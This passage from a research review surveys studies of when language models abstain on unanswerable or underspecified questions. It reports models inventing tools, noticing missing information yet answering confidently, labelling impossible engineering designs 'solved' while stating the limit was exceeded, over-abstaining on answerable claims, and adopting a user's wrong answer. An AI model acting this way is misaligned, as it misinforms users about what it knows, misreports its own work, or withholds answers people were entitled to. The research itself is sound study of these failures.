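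This behavior was hard to undo. Telling the trained model not to use any tool it had not been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training on honest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Whether longer reasoning makes it worse

Researchers can vary how long a model reasons without retraining it. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning generally made the model more accurate on answerable problems, while abstention stayed level or fell. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on two of the four test sets. On the other two, it usually stopped well before the limit, so raising the limit changed little.

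o1, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, showed a different pattern. It abstained on 63% of the unanswerable graduate-level science questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its abstention rates differed by at most 3 percentage points between settings. OpenAI does not disclose what the setting changes, so these results are hard to compare with those from the fixed limits.

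Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off. In Yin and colleagues' tests, when Qwen3-8B had no tools, it invented them in 4.1% of cases without reasoning and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four requests out of 296. When it had an irrelevant tool, the rate rose much more with reasoning, from 36.2% to 56.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose by about 4 percentage points in both cases.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to fill in missing information. In the bolts problem, s1.1 went through several construction projects before choosing a bridge. A model could just as well use the extra reasoning to check whether the question has an answer. Reasoning models often do detect that something is missing but answer anyway.

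### Whether the finding holds for newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, as do those that Shi and colleagues trained. Most of Yin and colleagues' main results also come from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models are old by late 2026, and developers have since trained their products to be more honest about what they do not know. Most repeats on newer models have nevertheless produced results in the same direction.

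Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on questions that called for an answer, while the reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern. Better answers from the reasoning versions could explain part of that reversal, but the researchers also report that these versions abstained less well. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than a group of 83 people, although the people had an easier task because they saw examples first and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

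*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the largest comparison of the same models with and without reasoning, tested 27 models on questions about features added to the game Minecraft after the models were trained. Thirteen of the models could switch their reasoning on and off. When these models answered from memory alone, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased it in none. When they also received passages from an older version of a Minecraft wiki, the effect of reasoning varied from model to model.

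When models stopped abstaining, they often denied that the thing they were asked about existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B reasoned and then replied that no such item existed, so it would provide 0 points. The item exists and provides 4. Thakur and colleagues count such a reply as a failure because a model cannot know what the game's developers have added since its training, but AbstentionBench counts pointing out a mistaken assumption as abstention. When Thakur and colleagues tried a more lenient rule that also accepted denials, their finding about reasoning changed. The stricter rule suits this case better, since a user who believed the reply would be misinformed, but it also means that their result and AbstentionBench's measure slightly different losses of abstention.

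Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed models a photograph of a scene and gave them instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, such as "move that over there" with nothing to indicate what or where. Higher reasoning settings lowered abstention in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, while model size hardly mattered. Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that reasoning can reduce abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that reasoning slightly helped the smallest models to abstain but made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse at it, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that it made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions.

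Instructions about abstention had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4 Mini than on the small model Yin and colleagues trained. An explicit policy on when to abstain raised its abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3% on 1,000 of the robot instructions. All 1,000 called for abstention, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. The result shows that GPT-5.4 Mini could abstain, but not that it could tell which instructions it should carry out.

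None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and few separate the effect of the training from the effect of reasoning at length. There is also evidence that developers can avoid the problem, since OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA. But SimpleQA tests memory for facts, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the model would notice that a problem is missing a fact.

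## What happens between noticing a gap and answering

A reasoning model that answers a question with a missing fact may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Suppose Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and asks how many are left. The answer depends on how many slices the pizza had, which she doesn't say. A model that replies "three" may have overlooked this, which is a failure of detection. Or it may have written "the total isn't given, so assume 12" in its reasoning and left that out of its reply, which is a failure of expression. Kirichenko and colleagues noted that models sometimes express doubts in their reasoning that they omit from the final answer, but did not count how often this happens.

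### Counting what the reasoning notices

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* does count it. A judge model reads each response to an underspecified question and decides whether the response recognises that something is missing, and whether its final answer abstains. This gives a detection rate, an abstention rate, and a third measure:

abstention at detection = (questions where the model noticed the gap and abstained) / (questions where it noticed the gap).

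The researchers divide the abstention rate by the detection rate. This is valid only if every abstention follows a detection, as it did in all 200 abstentions that five annotators checked. The judge agreed with human labels about 96% of the time on both detection and abstention.

The models in the comparison did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the underspecified ones. A closer analysis covered two open models, mostly on mathematics but also on history, science and medical diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the gap in 45.3% of the underspecified questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Each model abstained on only about 40% of the questions where it had noticed the gap.

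DeepSeek failed to abstain on 81.4% of the questions. It missed the gap on 54.7% of all questions and noticed it but still answered on 26.7%, so about a third of its failures came after it had noticed the gap. For Qwen, the share was about 40%.

This division depends on what the model writes. A brief doubt that the model soon dismisses may count as detection, while a gap that the model never mentions counts as a miss, even if it affects the model's internal activity.

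### Reading solvability from internal activity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of five open reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave the models the altered mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* and told them to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The table shows how the models responded to 284 unanswerable problems.

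| Model | Abstained (%) | Gave an answer (%) | Never finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9 | 25.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 |

The most common failure was to keep reasoning until the 10,000-token limit. Given a problem that used the symbol ⊗ for an undefined operation, one model repeatedly wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information and went back to the wording, without ever concluding. A model that does this has noticed the gap but has neither abstained nor answered. On easier word problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B ran out of tokens only 16% of the time but gave an unsupported answer 53% of the time.

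Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and demanded an answer, to find out what the models had noticed. The models said "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the unfinished cases and in a notable share of the cases that ended in an invented answer. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, they often gave the right reason. Both tests probably overstate what the models knew, because a long chain of reasoning offers many chances to say "I don't know", and the request for an explanation reveals that the problem has no answer.

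The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where x is the output of one layer's attention mechanism at one token, θ is a set of weights fitted to labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability that the question is unanswerable. They fitted one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, kept the best layer for each model, and averaged its estimates over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and in most models it passed 80% by the end. Given one unanswerable and one answerable problem, the probes scored the unanswerable one higher 88% to 94% of the time. They did about as well on word problems from a collection they had not been trained on.

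A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. Some of the information may come from the written reasoning, since the internal activity of a model that has just written "this lacks sufficient information" will reflect those words. That would explain part of the rise in accuracy and make the probe less independent of the text than it seems.

Acting on the probe's estimate provides better evidence. When the estimate passed a threshold, Liu and colleagues demanded an answer, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B said "I don't know" to 30% of the problems. Adding a reminder that the question might lack information and that the model must not guess raised the figure to 78%. Across the whole test, the full method, which also ended the reasoning early, raised this model's abstention from 17% to 61%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage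 points in any of the five models. Most of the added abstentions came with a correct reason, so the models were not just following an instruction to abstain.

Ending the reasoning early without the reminder increased abstention by less, and it increased invented answers in all five models. Making the model conclude early is evidently not enough, even when the probe indicates that the problem is unanswerable. But the reminder also tells the model that there are signs of missing information, so it helps the model detect the gap as well as express it. Not all of the gain can therefore be attributed to knowledge that the model already had but did not express.

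The decision can also be visible before the model writes anything. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computes a margin from a model's internal state at the end of the question, with positive values favouring an answer and negative ones favouring abstention. The margin's sign matched the model's subsequent behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions tended to have lower margins, so the models' internal states partly reflected that the questions were unanswerable. Yet on average 27% of these questions still had positive margins, from 11% in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. In those cases, the margin may have been lowered, but not enough to make the model abstain.

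### How a familiar name can switch off abstention

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not how that information affects the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as a sport or a person. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

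Claude completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, Claude apologised and said it could not find a record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to activate whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, making the model likely to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names make it more likely to decline.

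Asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and features linked to well-known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers switched on those features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes led it to give replies such as "Underspecified".

This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The false answer was therefore a failure of detection, because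 the features responded to a familiar name even though the model lacked knowledge of what the person wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how often they operate. The changes they made to the features to alter the model's answers were much larger than the features' normal variations. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

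Ferrando and colleagues earlier found a similar inclination to decline in Gemma 2, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B starts out inclined to answer. All 147 of its refusals in that study concerned events after its training data ended, and the researchers found no internal feature that marked an invented answer. They suggest that the starting inclination depends on the training that follows next-word prediction. The pickleball example fits this, since Claude guessed freely when it was only continuing text. Because models differ in this way, a circuit found in one company's model is weak evidence of how another model decides, or of how either would handle a pizza problem that omits the number of slices.

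### Strengthening the signal

If a model has internal features for abstaining, strengthening them should make it abstain more. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model that answers questions about images. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity using a few active features. To find the features related to abstaining, they compared unanswerable questions on which the model had correctly abstained with answerable questions it had got right.

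They took the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering, and added up the directions of each group to get v_A and v_C. As the model read the prompt, they changed its internal state h to

h + g · α · (v_A − v_C).

Here α sets the maximum strength of the change, and g, which ranges from 0 to 1, is higher when the abstention features are already active. The method therefore mainly amplifies a signal the model has already produced, and should have little effect on most answerable questions.

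On UNK-VQA, a set of image questions, steering raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. An instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking raised correct abstention to 93.8% but cut accuracy on answerable questions to 6.1%. Steering narrowly achieved the best balance of the methods tested. The harmonic mean of its two accuracies was 38.7%, compared with 38.2% for a version without the sparse autoencoder and 35.2% for the unmodified model.

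The benefit of steering also depended on why a question was unanswerable. A second benchmark paired each unsolvable question with a solvable version, and the model had to handle both correctly. When the question did not fit the image, steering raised the success rate from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method. When the only problem was a missing correct option, steering reached 30.2%, while rejecting the model's low-probability answers reached 41.3%.

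Hasanov and colleagues found a similar divide in Qwen3.5-2B, using text alone. Steering raised correct abstention on mathematics problems from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about 2 points. It did not help on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They suggest that features read at the end of the prompt can capture a contradiction in the question, but not a gap that appears only once the model has combined the passages. They conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention.

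### How the conversation changes the decision

Wording can also change how often a model abstains when the evidence stays the same. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave each of four open models hard research questions it had already answered wrongly from memory. They then asked again with passages attached, sometimes putting the model's wrong answer into the conversation. In one version, an earlier assistant turn read "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

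Adding a suggested answer to neutral evidence, meaning passages on the topic that contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one, changed abstention by the following percentage points.

| Model | Confident earlier answer | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | −0.2 | −0.4 |

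Gemma abstained on 383 questions when no answer was suggested. When an earlier turn confidently gave a wrong answer, Gemma still abstained on 190 of them, but it adopted that answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The passages were the same in both cases. This looks like a failure of expression, although a model could also treat a confident earlier answer as evidence, assuming that something had supported it.

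The rise in gpt-oss is harder to interpret because, as Pagadala and colleagues point out, the insisting user also changed the task by asking for confirmation. A model that replies that it cannot confirm the claim counts as abstaining, even if it would have guessed when asked an ordinary question. The speaker changed as well as the wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pressure from that of the request.

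The insisting user also led gpt-oss to abstain more often when the passages contained the right answer. Its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron had the opposite problem, abstaining on fewer than 1% of the questions with neutral evidence, whatever the conversation contained, while the other three models abstained on 32% to 58%. Models evidently differ a great deal in the balance between detecting a gap and expressing it, but Nemotron's answers alone don't show whether it detected that the passages were inadequate.

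### How much of the failure is detection

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* trains models to abstain when they detect that information is missing. Its method, Judge-Then-Solve, has the model first list the known information and what the question requires, and then write either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The model learns this format from 1,091 examples and is then trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems.

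The reward gives 1 point for following the format, 1 for a final response that matches the verdict, and up to 1 more for the right outcome. On an incomplete problem, a model that writes "unanswerable" and abstains earns 3 points. One that writes "answerable" and answers earns 2, and one that writes "unanswerable" and answers anyway earns only 1. Contradicting a correct verdict therefore costs more than getting the verdict wrong. (A further adjustment of at most 0.1 points discourages long reasoning when the model fails to abstain.)

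On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one 2 and an abstention 1. Let q be the probability that the problem is incomplete, and c the chance of solving it if it is complete. Abstaining then earns 1 + 2q on average and answering earns 2 + (1 − q)c, so abstaining is better only when

q > (1 + c)/(2 + c).

This threshold ranges from one half, when the model has no chance of solving the problem, to two thirds, when the model is certain to solve the problem if it is solvable.

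The next table divides the underspecified questions by outcome. "Instruction" means prompting the untrained model to check first whether it has all the necessary information. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same kind of mixture without the verdict format.

| Model and method | Gap not noticed (%) | Noticed but answered (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
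| DeepSeek, instruction | 43.5 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary training | 35.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen, instruction | 27.2 | 7.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 30.6 | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1 | 0.5 | 72.4 |

(For Qwen after ordinary training, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8% where its table has 69.4%. The higher figure would mean that the model noticed the gap but answered anyway in 14.2% of cases.)

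Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminates cases where a model notices a gap but answers anyway, but much of this comes from the format, since a model that has written "unanswerable" must stop. The improvement in noticing gaps is more informative, and it is large only for DeepSeek. For Qwen, a run with similar training but no verdict format abstained 69.2% of the time, only 3 points less than Judge-Then-Solve, and noticed more of the gaps. Each version was trained only once, so the 3-point difference may be due to chance.

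The training also caused some over-abstention. Before Judge-Then-Solve, both models answered all the complete questions, but afterward DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and Qwen 5.3%. The share of complete questions answered correctly fell by 5 points for DeepSeek and 4 for Qwen.

In roughly 60% to 67% of failures, the unchanged models did not notice the gap. In the rest, they noticed it but did not say so in the answer. These shares come from two open models and mostly from mathematics, and they change with the prompt. The instruction to check removed most of the failures of expression and also increased detection by 11 points in DeepSeek and 20 in Qwen, so the models were able to find some of the gaps they had missed. Probe evidence also suggests this. The probe for this DeepSeek model ranked an unanswerable problem above an answerable one 91% of the time, although on a different set of questions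 the model's reasoning mentioned fewer than half of the gaps.

An instruction or a required format removes most failures of expression, so they seem easier to fix than failures of detection. Qwen, at least, still missed about 27% of the gaps whether it had the instruction or the new training.

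## How models behave when "insufficient evidence" is one of the permitted answers

A test that offers "not enough information" as an answer can detect two errors: giving a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient, and choosing "not enough information" when the evidence settles the question. To detect both, the test must include some questions that the evidence settles and some that it doesn't, because a model that always abstained would get all of the unsettled ones right.

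### Checking a claim against evidence

One claim says two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage supplied with it reports that two people who threw bacon each got eight months in prison, but doesn't name them. Professional annotators labelled the claim as supported, as did a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter version answered that there was not enough information, because nothing tied the names to the event.

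The claim comes from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated. Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open models the same passages for 300 of these claims, mixing the annotators' evidence with passages about other claims. Only 45 of the 300 claims had the label "not enough information".

| Model | Correct (of 300) | Replied "not enough information" | Supported claims right (of 105) | Undecidable claims right (of 45) | Definite verdicts that were right (%) |
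|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 186 | 93 | 72 | 33 | 75 |
| Qwen 27B | 156 | 151 | 44 | 38 | 81 |
| Gemma 31B | 157 | 139 | 44 | 36 | 76 |
| Nemotron 30B | 99 | 218 | 19 | 42 | 72 |

The larger models abstained far more often and were not much more accurate when they decided. Nemotron correctly answered "insufficient evidence" for 42 of the 45 undecidable claims, but only because it gave that answer for most of the other claims too. The researchers had developed their prompt with the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so a different set-up might narrow the gap. The prompt also required evidence for the whole claim, and the 27B model applied this requirement more literally than the annotators did.

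Systems built for a competition on the same dataset had the opposite weakness. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes seven entries, which had to use open models on a single graphics processor and take at most about a minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system scored above 0.1 on either the claims with too little evidence or those with conflicting evidence. Poor searching may explain some of these low scores, because the systems had to find their own evidence. The two verdicts also applied to only 13 claims in one sample of 100 that followed the dataset's mix, so a system that never used them would lose little overall.

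### Making a claim undecidable

The obvious way to make a claim undecidable is to remove its evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with the same 300 claims, and their systems still gave verdicts on some of them. The 9B model's verdicts matched the annotators' label 63% of the time and the 27B model's 81%. Always answering "refuted" would have matched 35%, so the models were evidently not guessing blindly. They may have memorized some of the answers, and the remaining passages may also have helped, since the researchers chose ones on related topics. The label "undecidable" was therefore not entirely accurate for every claim.

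Other verdicts were plain mistakes. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A system, in which several copies of the 9B model proposed and checked findings, labeled it refuted. The passage it cited came from an unrelated news story and was about a prank website called React 365.

A model seems less likely to abstain when the evidence is relevant but inconclusive than when it is irrelevant. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 65 claims that annotators had marked as undecidable, all about topics on Wikipedia. When the 9B model could search only a few dozen passages, most of them about something else, it got 49 of the 65 right. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject, usually declared the claim supported or refuted, and got only 14 right. The researchers did not check whether those pages justified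 any of the verdicts, so some of the 51 apparent errors may reflect evidence that the annotators missed.

The same study measured over-abstention. Ten models from eight families were given identical passages for 215 claims with a definite label, and their systems returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the claims. For 26 claims, at least seven of the ten systems did so. The researchers had not checked that the passages were sufficient, so gaps in the evidence may partly explain the abstentions on those 26 claims.

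They did trace the evidence in a separate run with the 9B model. In that run, the system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims with a definite label, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model had abstained on 15 and given a definite verdict on 18, which automatic checks then replaced. One of the 18 claims said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", so in the final output the model's error looked like an abstention.

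### Deciding whether a conclusion follows

In logic tests, the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, given a set of premises. For example, the premises might be that Rex is a dog and that all mammals are warm-blooded, and the conclusion that Rex is warm-blooded. The strict answer is "unknown", because the premises don't include the fact that dogs are mammals, though most people would answer "true".

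The three labels have exact definitions, as long as the premises don't contradict each other:

- True: the conclusion holds in every situation in which the premises hold.
- False: the conclusion fails in every such situation.
- Unknown: the conclusion holds in some of these situations and fails in others.

For small problems, a program can check all the situations, so the label does not depend on annotators' judgement. Invented names and properties also keep a model from answering from memory. A test designer can turn a true or false item into an unknown one by deleting a premise, but must check that the remaining premises don't still settle the answer.

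The stroke-risk cases of Watanabe and colleagues have this structure. The scoring rule and the patient's notes are the premises, and "unable to determine" is the unknown label. The models that filled in a plausible value for a missing item assumed something the premises didn't state, as does a reader who assumes that dogs are mammals.

Fact-checking is a similar task but uses a looser standard of proof. One claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators marked the claim as refuted, while the 9B model answered that there was not enough information. By the logical definition the model was right, since a film can be both. Five of its 15 abstentions in the traced run were of this kind. In another four, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators treated this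 as refutation, but the model's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not discuss the event itself.

Four more needed an arithmetic or evaluative step, such as dividing two stated counts to check a percentage. These are clearer cases of over-abstention because the evidence contained the information needed to answer. Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to propose these categories and treat them as exploratory. They suggest telling the model which inferences it may make. Without such a rule, an over-abstention rate partly measures how far the model's standard of proof differs from the annotators'.

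### Mathematics with a missing or impossible condition

Jenny's pizza problem has many possible answers because she never says how many slices there were. A test designer can prove that such a problem lacks a condition by finding two different answers that fit the stated conditions. A problem can also be unanswerable because its conditions allow no answer, as when an engineer asks how a beam will behave under a load that would already have made it collapse.

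Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested 12 models on such designs in October 2026. Their problems concerned steel beams under load and turbine disks spinning at high speed. Two independent programs calculated the limit c at which each beam would collapse or each disk burst. For a stated load or speed d, the margin is

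m = d/c − 1.

The design is impossible if m is above zero. One beam had a load factor of 2.211 and a limit of 1.701, so its load was 30% above the collapse load. The problem asked for four quantities. Three did not depend on the stated load and still had valid answers, but the fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, had no valid answer. The model had to label its whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

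| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs wrongly rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |

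The best models accepted no impossible designs and rejected no possible ones. GPT-6 Luna rejected most of the impossible designs but also nearly half of the possible ones. Opus 5 accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because no model's median error was above 0.014% when Yang and Wang asked separately for the limits, and some of the beams Opus 5 accepted were 10% to 30% beyond collapse. For the beam in the example, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse limit, but still gave a bending moment and reported "solved".

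Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when asked for a full answer with a single status. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and wrongly rejected none of the 40 possible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on beams, also made no errors on the narrower question. Because the two questions were asked in separate calls, this comparison cannot show what a model noticed while writing a full answer. But in 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design, Opus 5 stated that the design exceeded its limit, so in at least some of the failures it recognized the problem but did not report it in the status.

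Yang and Wang tested two other explanations. The first was that the original beam problems left one assumption unstated, and under a different reading 14 of the 20 impossible beams were possible. When Yang and Wang stated the assumption and said that the figures were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20, compared with none under the original wording in the same run. The second was that Opus 5 might have avoided "cannot solve" because that label would discard the three valid answers. It should then have rejected more designs when there were no valid answers to lose, but it rejected 14 of 20 when there were none and 18 of 20 when there were three.

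Some models did better when the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers. The researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 9 for a wrong one and gave 0 for "cannot solve". Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5 and 9 respectively, with no wrong rejections. But under the same prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected 16 of 20 possible beams. The prompt also reminded the models that they could decline, so the penalty may not be what caused the improvement.

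### Answering from retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model whatever they find. Suppose a user asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, and the search returns only a passage about a new bobsleigh event. The model may still answer from its training data that the closing ceremony was on 20 February. That date is correct, but the passage doesn't support it.

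*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. This depends on the question and the context, not on what a particular model remembers. Large proprietary models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude answered well when the context was sufficient, but when it was not, they tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller models often abstained or made errors even with sufficient context. Models also often answered correctly from memory when the context was insufficient, so counting every answer given without sufficient context as a failure would exaggerate how often models mislead users.

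In the AVeriTeC experiment, by contrast, the larger models abstained more. That experiment used different tasks and newer models, and its two Qwen models came from the same family, whereas Joren and colleagues compared models that differed in both size and developer. Size alone evidently doesn't determine which error a model makes.

Irrelevant documents can also lead a model to decline questions it could have answered correctly from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that this happened most often when every retrieved passage was irrelevant. It counts as over-abstention only if the model is allowed to answer from memory, so the test instructions must specify whether it is.

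A label of sufficient or insufficient also leaves out the cases in between. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu, 2026) grades evidence on five levels, one of which covers partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports that Zhang and Wu found models answering too readily when the evidence conflicted. It also cites an experiment by Setiawan on small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

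Mohammadi's own pilot divides each question into three parts and supplies material for one, two or all of them. In one case, a person moving to Britain asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. The material says that they must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the entitlement is. It therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for everyone, though that is an easy conclusion to draw.

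When the prompt merely called the material a reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts missing from the material, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence instructing them to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Haiku withheld none. These older, smaller models could evidently abstain, but by default they used the material to supplement information from their training.

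The remaining errors were subtler. For example, a model would turn a statement that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 into "the score needed is 6.5". Such errors are hard to count. Under the stricter instruction, the share of Haiku's answers to covered parts that added an unsupported claim was 2% with Haiku as the judge and 17% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. Mohammadi labelled 30 of the parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. The pilot has only 30 cases, all by one author, but it shows that people and models can disagree about whether an answer goes beyond its evidence even when the material is a few sentences long.

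### Both errors in the models of late 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". A second version replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. The models did not see the papers and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

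| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed (%) | Abstained, correct answer removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. A model that cannot identify the correct answer also cannot detect that it is missing, so a small increase does not always mean that the model ignored the change.

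Sol's result is harder to justify. The published rates imply that it chose the correct answer about 58% of the time when that answer was listed. If Sol picked at random among the four options whenever it couldn't identify the correct answer, it could identify about 43% of the answers. Removing the correct answers should then have raised its abstention rate by roughly 43 percentage points, but the rate rose by 1.9. This estimate is rough because ruling out some options would also raise the score, but that would not easily explain so large a gap.

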